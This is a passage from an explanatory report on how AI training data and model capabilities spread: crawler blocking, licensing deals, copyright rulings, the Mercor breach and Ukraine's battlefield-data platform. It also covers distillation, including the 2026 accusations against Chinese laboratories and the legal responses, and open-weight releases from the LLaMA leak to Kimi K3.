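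The trend continued in 2025. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6 percent of the million most popular websites, and 25.2 percent of the top thousand, completely blocked GPTBot that summer. These are percentages of sites rather than tokens, so they aren't directly comparable with Longpre and colleagues' figures.

A robots.txt file is only a request. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that the file can't state a price and that a site can't use it to check whether a visitor calling itself GPTBot really is GPTBot. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler to get into sites that had barred it. Perplexity disputed this.

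Requests to sites that use Cloudflare pass through its servers, so it can refuse AI crawlers rather than rely on them to obey a text file. In July 2025, Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers by default, unless they had permission, on every site that joined from then on (Cloudflare, 2025). A year later it announced a stricter rule, under which it would block training crawlers from any page with advertisements from 15 September 2026 unless the owner chose otherwise, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026). Cloudflare also sells publishers a way to charge AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in these blocks.

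### Licences and lawsuits

Publishers that block crawlers can sell access to their text. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists 24 large deals made since 2020. OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years to use content from its newspapers, and Google pays about $60 million a year for Reddit posts. Microsoft paid $5,000 per book for some HarperCollins non-fiction titles, with half going to the author. Most of the licences are non-exclusive, so publishers can sell access to the same archive again. Only seven of the 24 deals pay the people who created the material. Cloudflare counted more than 50 major agreements between publishers and AI companies in the year to July 2026, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

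These prices favour rich companies. Five weeks of the Reddit licence cost about as much as the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for the final training run of its V3 model.

The most important court cases over training data have involved books. In 2020 the programmer Shawn Presser compiled Books3, the text of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site, and EleutherAI included it in The Pile. Meta used Books3 to train the first LLaMA. A Danish anti-piracy group got the main host of Books3 to remove it in August 2023, but by then people had been downloading it for almost three years.

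Anthropic had downloaded Books3 too, along with millions of books from other pirate libraries, and several authors sued. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup in San Francisco ruled that training a model on books was fair use, the exception in American copyright law for uses such as criticism and research. He ruled that buying and scanning printed books for training was also fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Facing a trial over that library, Anthropic settled in September for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. It also had to delete the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy any models.

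If Judge Alsup is right, a company can buy a second-hand copy of a book for a few dollars and scan it, instead of paying $5,000 for a licence or using a pirate library. Judge Chhabria disagreed the same week in a suit against Meta. He ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered little evidence of harm, but he thought that training on books without permission would be illegal in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works. No American appeals court had settled the disagreement by the end of 2025.

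The law also differs between countries. Japan has allowed companies to analyse copyrighted works for machine learning since 2019, unless this unreasonably harms the owner. The European Union allows it unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on, because the weights did not store them. Getty Images, which brought the case, had dropped its claim about the training itself because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain. A week later, a court in Munich found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised German song lyrics.

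### Why the limits spare old copies

All of these restrictions work better on future collection than on text already copied. If a newspaper put twenty years of articles online and blocked every AI crawler at the start of 2024, a developer with earlier snapshots would still have all twenty years. By 2030 it would lack the newest six years out of 26, or 23 percent of the archive. Because the missing text is the most recent, Longpre and colleagues expect the restrictions to push training data towards older material.

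A developer can remove text from its own copy of an old dataset, but not from anyone else's. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose Swiss developers removed text from their copy of FineWeb if the source site had since barred AI crawlers, even though Common Crawl had collected it before the ban. The Anthropic settlement's order to delete files likewise applied only to Anthropic, and other people kept their copies of Books3.

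*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without the pages whose owners had opted out, and found that excluding those pages caused no significant loss in performance. The models were small enough for a university to train, and the performance gap may grow as more sites opt out. Still, the result suggests that blocking has done more to raise the price of fresh text than to keep anyone from training a good general model.

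Limits on collecting new text also affect some companies more than others. A lawsuit can be expensive for a company with offices and customers in the United States, and one cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. An American publisher would find it much harder to collect damages from a laboratory that trains its models in China and gives the weights away. Companies in Japan can legally use text in ways that might get a competitor sued elsewhere. The EU has tried to reduce this difference. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models sold in Europe to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and the preamble extends this to training done in other countries. A developer that doesn't need the European market can ignore the rule. As a result, the companies that follow the rules most carefully pay for text that others use without permission.

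### Data that was never public

Much of the data that now distinguishes one model from another was never on a website. A company with a popular product sees what millions of users ask and which answers they reject. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe this as an unpriced exchange in which users get a cheap or free service and the company gets training data. The company doesn't have to publish this data, and a competitor with fewer users can't collect it by crawling the web.

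Companies also pay professionals to write difficult tasks and grade the answers, and they buy training environments. These are programs, such as simulated accounting software, in which a model attempts a task and a checker tests whether it succeeded. A computer could check the answers to the problems DeepSeek used for R1, but extending the method to law or medicine requires experts to write the problems and the rules for grading the answers.

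A market has developed around this work. Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires experts for AI laboratories, had annual revenue of around $450 million in 2025. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Chinese suppliers followed the American ones by about six months to a year. Its sources quoted prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user working through a task, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a job. At seven yuan to the dollar, ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost between $1.4 million and $4.3 million. A friend at DeepSeek advised the founder of one profitable app to give up the product and sell the data.

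Chinese laboratories also buy from American suppliers. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a November 2026 Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Some of this pays for training environments, though nobody has published a separate figure for them. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and wants more Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that the founders of two competing suppliers have criticised Mercor for selling to China, and that its chief executive has denied that it helps anyone copy American models. Private data can therefore cross borders quite openly when the supplier is willing to sell, and a laboratory without contacts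 among surgeons or tax lawyers can hire a company that has them.

### What the Mercor breach exposed

In March 2026 hackers hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many developers use to connect their programs to AI services. Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. On 30 March the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have four terabytes of Mercor's data. Copying that much takes 53 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, the speed assumed earlier.

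Mercor confirmed a breach, but in the first weeks it did not confirm how much the hackers had taken or whether the files they showed were genuine. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* describes the samples that Lapsus$ posted, which included internal messages, records of support requests and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The best-documented harm is to the contractors. *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (Bindley, 2026) reports at least seven class-action lawsuits by late April. The contractors allege that the breach exposed their recorded job interviews, face scans and screenshots from their computers.

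It is much less certain whether the hackers got valuable training data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The fear was that the files would reveal how the laboratories train their models, because the instructions a laboratory gives contractors show which skills it is working on and what it counts as a good answer. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, acknowledges that outsiders don't know how many expert-written tasks or trade secrets were among the files. He expects that Chinese laboratories would try to obtain such data but has no evidence that any bought it.

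The alleged asking price for non-exclusive use of the files was $1 million. Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so that would have covered about sixteen hours of their work. The price could have been a bargain, or it may mean that the files contained little of value. A buyer would also have to trust a criminal's description of four terabytes of files.

The breach is good evidence that a supplier can be easier to steal from than its customers. Mercor worked for several leading laboratories, and the attackers got in through third-party software. Ding needed a job at Google to steal Google's files, but a laboratory's data may be held by a contractor whose security the laboratory doesn't control. The breach is not evidence that stolen expert data has improved anyone's model.

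### How data loses value while every copy stays intact

Copying a dataset leaves the original unchanged, but the owner may still be worse off. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this emergent rivalry and attribute it to wide use, contamination and age.

Part of the loss is commercial. Suppose a laboratory pays $1 million for a thousand difficult tax problems, trains on them, and sells accountants $3 million more in subscriptions because its model is now the best at tax. If the supplier sells the same problems to four competitors, all five models will be good at tax and accountants will have no reason to prefer one. Each model still learns as much from the problems, but no laboratory gains an advantage over the other four, which explains why buyers pay extra for exclusive access.

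Once test questions have leaked into training data, even a perfect copy of the benchmark is almost useless as a test, although it may still be useful for training.

Data about things that change, such as prices or software, also goes out of date. Someone who steals a copy has to steal again to get the next version, while a customer with a contract receives updates regularly. Google, for example, pays Reddit for a licence that includes continuing access to new posts.

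Buyers of data struggle to judge what they are paying for, as Arrow described, and they can't tell from the files whether the seller had the right to sell them. The Chinese buyers that 虎嗅网 describes test quality by training models with and without a supplier's data, and they blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. This testing requires compute, so a laboratory with plenty of chips is also better at choosing which data to buy. Even well-known datasets can be flawed. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, after it found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks it checked, which it had selected because models often failed them.

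### Ukraine's battlefield footage

Ukraine has found a way to let others train AI models on its battlefield footage without giving them a copy. Its army has filmed the war against Russia from drones since 2022, and developers of autonomous drones want the footage because a test range cannot reproduce real camouflage, smoke and electronic jamming. On 12 March 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukrainian companies and foreign partners could train on it. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026) describes a government resolution to permit this and a collection of millions of images from tens of thousands of flights.

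Ukraine's partners train AI models on its battlefield data through a Ukrainian platform that does not give them the sensitive data itself, according to Briefly's *Ukraine allows allies to train AI models on its battlefield data*. The Ukrainian defence-technology agency Brave1 had opened a secure facility for this work in January, according to CEPA, a research institute in Washington. The partners get models trained on real combat data, and Ukraine expects to get better autonomous weapons sooner. Ukraine gives access only to allies, so it can exclude Russia and decide who else may benefit. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, see the data as a source of leverage for a country without its own leading AI companies.

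This arrangement avoids the main weakness of a robots.txt file or a licence, both of which depend on how people behave once they have the text. The footage never leaves the platform, so nobody can resell it. Ukraine does lose control of the trained model, which contains some of the information in the footage and which a partner could presumably keep using after a dispute. But equipment and tactics at the front change within months or even weeks, so a model trained on last year's footage will gradually get worse at recognising current ones. Ukraine can keep adding new footage and can refuse it to a partner that breaks the terms.

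## Distillation: training on another company's model outputs

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also do it with OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, because customers get the models' answers even though they don't get the training data or weights. In 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American models on a very large scale without permission.

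### Two ways to copy a model

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software then samples a token from those probabilities. A student model can learn from all the teacher's probabilities or only from the sampled tokens.

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described the first method in 2015. If p_t(v) is the teacher's probability for token v at position t, and q_t(v) is the student's, training minimises

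L₁ = −Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log q_t(v)

The distillation loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. To calculate it, a trainer needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, which usually means having the teacher's weights. Companies that sell access to a model show customers the probabilities of a few likely tokens at most.

The second method needs only the text. If y_t is the token that the teacher wrote at position t, the loss is

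L₂ = −Σ_t log q_t(y_t)

Developers use this same loss to train models on web pages. Epoch AI notes that only the first method is strictly distillation, but most people now use the word for both.

Suppose the text so far is "The pump failed because it was". The teacher gives "old" a probability of 0.6, "worn" 0.3 and "rusty" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. With natural logarithms, the first loss is 1.02, and its minimum is 0.90. Training on it raises "old" and "worn" and lowers "rusty", moving all three toward the teacher's probabilities. If the student sees only that the teacher wrote "old", the second loss is 0.69, and training raises "old" and lowers the other two, even though the student's probability for "worn" is already below the teacher's.

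These errors cancel out over many samples, because the average of the second loss over everything the teacher might write equals the first. Enough text can therefore still make a good copy, even though it carries less information per token. Estimating the probability of "worn" with a standard error of five percentage points would take about 84 draws from the same position. Someone copying the model usually has one draw and has to make up for this with more text.

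A model's outputs also leave out anything its developer hides, such as its reasoning. A student model trained only on final answers gets no examples of how to reach them, which is one reason OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought. Anthropic has its models summarise their reasoning for the same purpose, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

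A strong model can help a competitor without serving as a teacher in this sense. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes customers who had its model Claude grade answers for another model's reinforcement learning, and others who had it write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

### How much a student learns

DeepSeek provided some of the best public evidence on distillation when it used R1's outputs to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI lists the scores in percent. MATH is a set of competition problems that are mostly easier than AIME's.

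| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student model scored about nine-tenths as high as R1 on AIME, and the smallest scored a little over a third as high. The smallest still solved most of the MATH problems but did poorly on GPQA, a four-choice test where guessing would score 25 percent. A small model can evidently learn a good deal of routine mathematics from a teacher without learning much graduate-level science.

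Distillation also worked much better than reinforcement learning at 32 billion parameters. A Qwen model of that size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning scored only 47 percent on AIME.

The student models learned from about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI classes this as training on full probabilities, but written examples fit the text-only method better. If it was text-only, anyone able to buy that many answers could have done the same. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the answers would have cost $40,000, about a seventh of the cost of R1's final training. So little text was enough because Alibaba had already trained the Qwen models on trillions of tokens.

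How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. For these Qwen models, Epoch AI found a saving of several times on GPQA and of orders of magnitude on MATH. It doubted estimates that far apart and looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers used other improvements too, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. The smaller models do noticeably worse on some other tests, especially those that require recalling facts.

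One comparison measures savings in data and the other in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold. If the factor were four, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would do as well as one with four-tenths without distillation. That is a much larger benefit than Epoch AI expects from copying methods, because the leader gains nothing comparable from a weaker model's answers. A follower that wants only one narrow skill can save far more.

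### Why copies still need reinforcement learning

A student model learns from text in which the teacher model wrote every previous step. When it works alone, it has to continue from its own steps, including mistakes the teacher would never have made. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and the teacher makes a fatal mistake on one step in 1,000 while the student makes one on one step in 100. The teacher finishes about 90 percent of such tasks and the student about 37 percent, although their success rates on a single step differ by less than one percentage point.

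Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own attempts, so it learns from the mistakes it makes. Epoch AI, citing the researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that a model typically needs a lot of this training to reason well across many kinds of tasks. A follower therefore has to acquire or build the training environments and needs the compute to run them.

Distillation can make later reinforcement learning work better. DeepSeek's algorithm learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails, and a student that has first copied a stronger model succeeds more often. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, went further and told Fox News that distillation lets a rival extract the abilities that the original model gained through reinforcement learning. The Qwen scores support his claim for competition mathematics, but they don't cover long tasks with software tools, which were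 among the main targets of the campaigns Anthropic describes.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers without permission. On 23 February, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Fox News, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of similar conduct in a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February.

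Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Outsiders can't check these counts because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it sells Claude and campaigns for export controls. But its account is detailed and fairly restrained. Klein admitted that Anthropic couldn't measure how much the three companies had gained, although he called the gains substantial. Anthropic also had no evidence that the Chinese government coordinated the companies. None of the three companies had replied to Fox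 News when it published its story.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a surprisingly small number, less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. MiniMax's campaign was much larger. Epoch AI estimates that 10 million exchanges would supply 100 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 tokens each.

In June Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators connected with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, which labels all these counts unverified. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly using Anthropic's Claude Fable to build its new model Kimi K3, as Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

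In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). The agencies claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it, which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed it.

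In November Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents, which The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one case it covered, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a large Qwen model. Researchers at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese.

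These documents are better evidence than the agencies' list because the researchers describe their own methods in public. They show that distilling American models is common in China. They don't show that the researchers used false accounts or that the leading Chinese models depend on distillation. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but contain no instruction to use American models.

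### How the companies and Beijing replied

Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The dates are consistent with both explanations. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on 9 June, and the White House made its accusation on 22 July. If customers could not use Fable before June, Moonshot had about six weeks to collect Fable's answers and train on them. That is long enough to refine a finished base model, but a new architecture would have had to be in place much earlier.

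American trade officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Tom's Hardware reported that Beijing later publicly rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to contain Chinese developers. One person told Reuters that some Chinese companies had asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

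Distillation also goes from Chinese models to American ones. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, among other models, to generate early training data.

### Does the agencies' list add up?

The agencies allege that DeepSeek used twelve American models to train "their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out after R1, including Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Grok 4 (July) and GPT-5 (August).

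Later versions could explain most of this. DeepSeek kept using the V3 and R1 names, updating V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then releasing V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. It could have trained the May update on Claude 3.7's answers and V3.1 on Grok 4's. But the list still conflicts with the agencies' own dates. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, which is too late to count as mid-2025. Only V3.2 came late enough for DeepSeek to have made much use of Sonnet 4.5.

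The list is least convincing about the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous by matching o1. The agencies claim that DeepSeek took reasoning abilities from American models to train R1. But o1 is not on the list, and the only listed models that had certainly been released by then were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, neither of which was a reasoning model. DeepSeek may still have used answers from those two models to train V3, on which it built R1.

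Other entries suggest careless editing. "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" are not OpenAI product names, though they may refer to versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets people build on them.

The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot name the source models and the skills supposedly copied, but they contain no logs, sample prompts or account records. Their only footnote cites DeepSeek's technical report for its training cost of $5.6 million, which the agencies call misleading because it leaves out the data obtained by distillation. The agencies may have good evidence that they can't publish. Without it, outsiders can learn more from the advisory about what the American government believes than about what DeepSeek did.

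Outsiders can look for signs of distillation in a model's word choices, since models trained on the same text tend to overuse the same words. Epoch AI mentions comparisons of this kind suggesting that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much these comparisons prove, and has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs. A model can also pick up another model's habits by accident, because many web pages now contain AI-written text.

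### Whether distillation closed the gap

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed.

The timing supports the two insiders. SCSP reads approximate values off a chart of Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. On that index, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023 and only about 3 in January 2025. The agencies date the earliest campaigns they describe from "at least late 2024", and nearly all of this narrowing had happened within a few months of that. By November 2025, after a year of alleged distillation, the gap had grown to about 9 points. It was 5 points in a later comparison of Claude Fable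 5 with Kimi K3.

The large distillation campaigns of 2025 and 2026 cannot have caused the earlier narrowing of the gap between American and Chinese models. But Chinese companies may have distilled American models before then without anyone noticing, and the gap might have grown further in 2025 without distillation. SCSP itself cautions that benchmark scores cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering.

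Some evidence from late 2026 suggests that distillation matters to at least one company. Z.AI missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). However, this is one person's account, and Z.AI also faced new limits on renting chips abroad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation slows the refinement of existing models, while limits on computing power slow the training of new ones.

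### Why a seller of answers also sells training data

Like Arrow's seller of information, a company that sells access to a model gives something away with every sale, because each answer is also a potential training example. A programmer who pays for a correct, well-explained solution gets the same text that a competitor would want for training. The seller's terms can forbid this training, but any answer that is useful to a reader is also useful for training a student model.

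A copyist is also hard to recognise from a single account. The first three campaigns Anthropic reported averaged about 690 exchanges per account. Klein said they lasted from weeks to months, and over three months that average would be fewer than eight exchanges a day. The operators linked to Alibaba used almost 25,000 accounts for about six weeks, averaging roughly 26 exchanges per account a day. Many programmers use a model that much. The campaigns stand out only when a company connects the accounts and sees thousands of them requesting variations on the same narrow task.

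Even perfect account monitoring would miss some of the model outputs available for distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought records of other people's conversations with American models. The original customers were genuine and behaved normally, so the model providers had nothing to detect. Buyers can't choose the questions, but they may get a wider range than their own staff would have thought of.

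### What companies can do

A company can make its model harder to copy by verifying customers' identities, limiting their usage, looking for coordinated accounts, and sharing warning signs with its competitors, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began to do in 2026. These measures can keep a competitor from copying the next model, but they can't take back answers the competitor already has.

Detection is also error-prone. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a copyist, and a detector catches 90 percent of copyists while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. Out of a million accounts, it would flag 900 copyists and 9,990 innocent customers. A company that closed every flagged account would lose about eleven innocent customers for each copyist. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected copyists, but then some innocent customers would pay for worse answers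 without being told.

Keeping the best models from the public would prevent distillation more effectively. Epoch AI notes that a leader could reserve them for itself or for selected customers, and a competitor can't distil a model it can't access. But the leader would give up most of the revenue, which a company that has spent billions on chips would be reluctant to do.

Anthropic publicly argues for stopping distillation partly on safety grounds. It says that copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and that anyone could use these copies if the developer published the weights. The loss of safeguards is plausible, because a company copying Claude has no reason to ask for examples of it refusing requests. But Anthropic's announcement includes no tests of the accused companies' models to support the claim.

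### What the law can do

Distillation is not in itself illegal, as the Reuters review notes. Breaking a company's terms is a matter of contract law, and an American company would struggle to enforce a judgment in China. Trade secret law is also hard to apply, since the company gave the model's answers to a paying customer.

A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would rely on sanctions instead. It would have the State Department identify and publicly name foreign companies that extract the capabilities of closed American models, according to *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a statement by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill. Those companies could then have their property blocked under sanctions or be added to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive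 American goods. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that the draft also encouraged a centre where companies could share information about attacks.

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). It then seems to have stalled. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, but not this one (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce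 it.

Critics think the bill defines extraction too broadly. According to Sun Media's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the definition relies heavily on violations of terms of service, which companies write themselves and can change at any time. The critics would rather limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it names, so that it doesn't simply repeat American AI companies' claims.

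A milder bill, introduced in October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define distillation attacks and publish voluntary advice on preventing them. It went to a House committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

The administration doesn't need a new law to put a company on the Entity List. By June, a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that such listings would be "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft. The Commerce Department listed a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba in November, but it cited the risk that the firm would divert chips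 to unauthorised users, not distillation. Alibaba called the decision a mistake and promised to fight it, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

A listing would make it harder for a company to get American chips, which export controls already restrict. Sanctions on its property and payments might hurt more, especially if it has customers abroad. Neither penalty would take back the answers the company had already collected or remove what its models had learned from them, so the threat mainly deters companies that still have something to lose by copying the next American model.

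## Open-weight models, from LLaMA to Kimi K3

A company that distils a rival's model must collect its answers and train its own model on them. A company that has the rival's weights can skip both steps, because the weights already contain the result of training. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese models with the most training compute took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). At the H100 speed, efficiency and rent assumed earlier, that much compute would cost about $37 million. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026) and would transfer in about 21 minutes at 10 gigabits a second.

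### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. They had to request access and accept a licence that barred commercial use. A week later the model's files were on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the leak as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

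The 4chan user had posted a torrent. Torrent software downloads pieces of a file from other users and shares the pieces it already has, so every download adds another source. People also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta sent takedown requests, but these could not remove the copies on people's own computers. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model took up 130 gigabytes, which would transfer in under two minutes at 10 gigabits a second.

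Users soon got LLaMA running on ordinary hardware. One ran the 65-billion-parameter model on a single Nvidia A100, a chip with at most 80 gigabytes of memory. The model would not fit at two bytes per parameter, so the user must have stored the parameters less precisely, a technique called quantisation. At one byte each, they take 65 gigabytes. Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory.

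In June 2023 two American senators complained to Meta that its vetting seemed to have been minimal. Their letter, summarised in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023) from Senator Josh Hawley's office, said the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". Stricter vetting might have delayed the leak, but such a scheme is hard to keep safe for long. If each approved researcher has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the files, the chance of a leak is about 10 percent with 100 researchers, 63 percent with 1,000 and over 99 percent with 5,000.

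### From Llama 2 to Kimi K3

Meta deliberately published the weights of its next models. Llama 2 came out in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most commercial use, and Llama 3 followed in April 2024. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

Meta then became less consistent about publishing weights. It kept those of Muse Spark private in April 2026 but published those of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. It also sold access to an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights on 4 November.

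The file sizes in this table are approximate. The last column shows the number of H100s needed just to hold the weights, assuming 80 gigabytes of memory per chip.

| Model | Weights available | Parameters | File size | H100 chips to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (largest) | February 2023, to approved researchers | 65 billion | 130 gigabytes | 2 |
| Llama 2 (largest) | July 2023 | 70 billion | 140 gigabytes | 2 |
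| Llama 3.1 (largest) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 810 gigabytes | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 670 gigabytes | 9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion | 65 gigabytes | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 terabytes | 20 |

Anyone can now download a model far better than LLaMA. The best open models no longer fit on a laptop or a single chip, though smaller ones such as gpt-oss still do.

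### What the weights reveal

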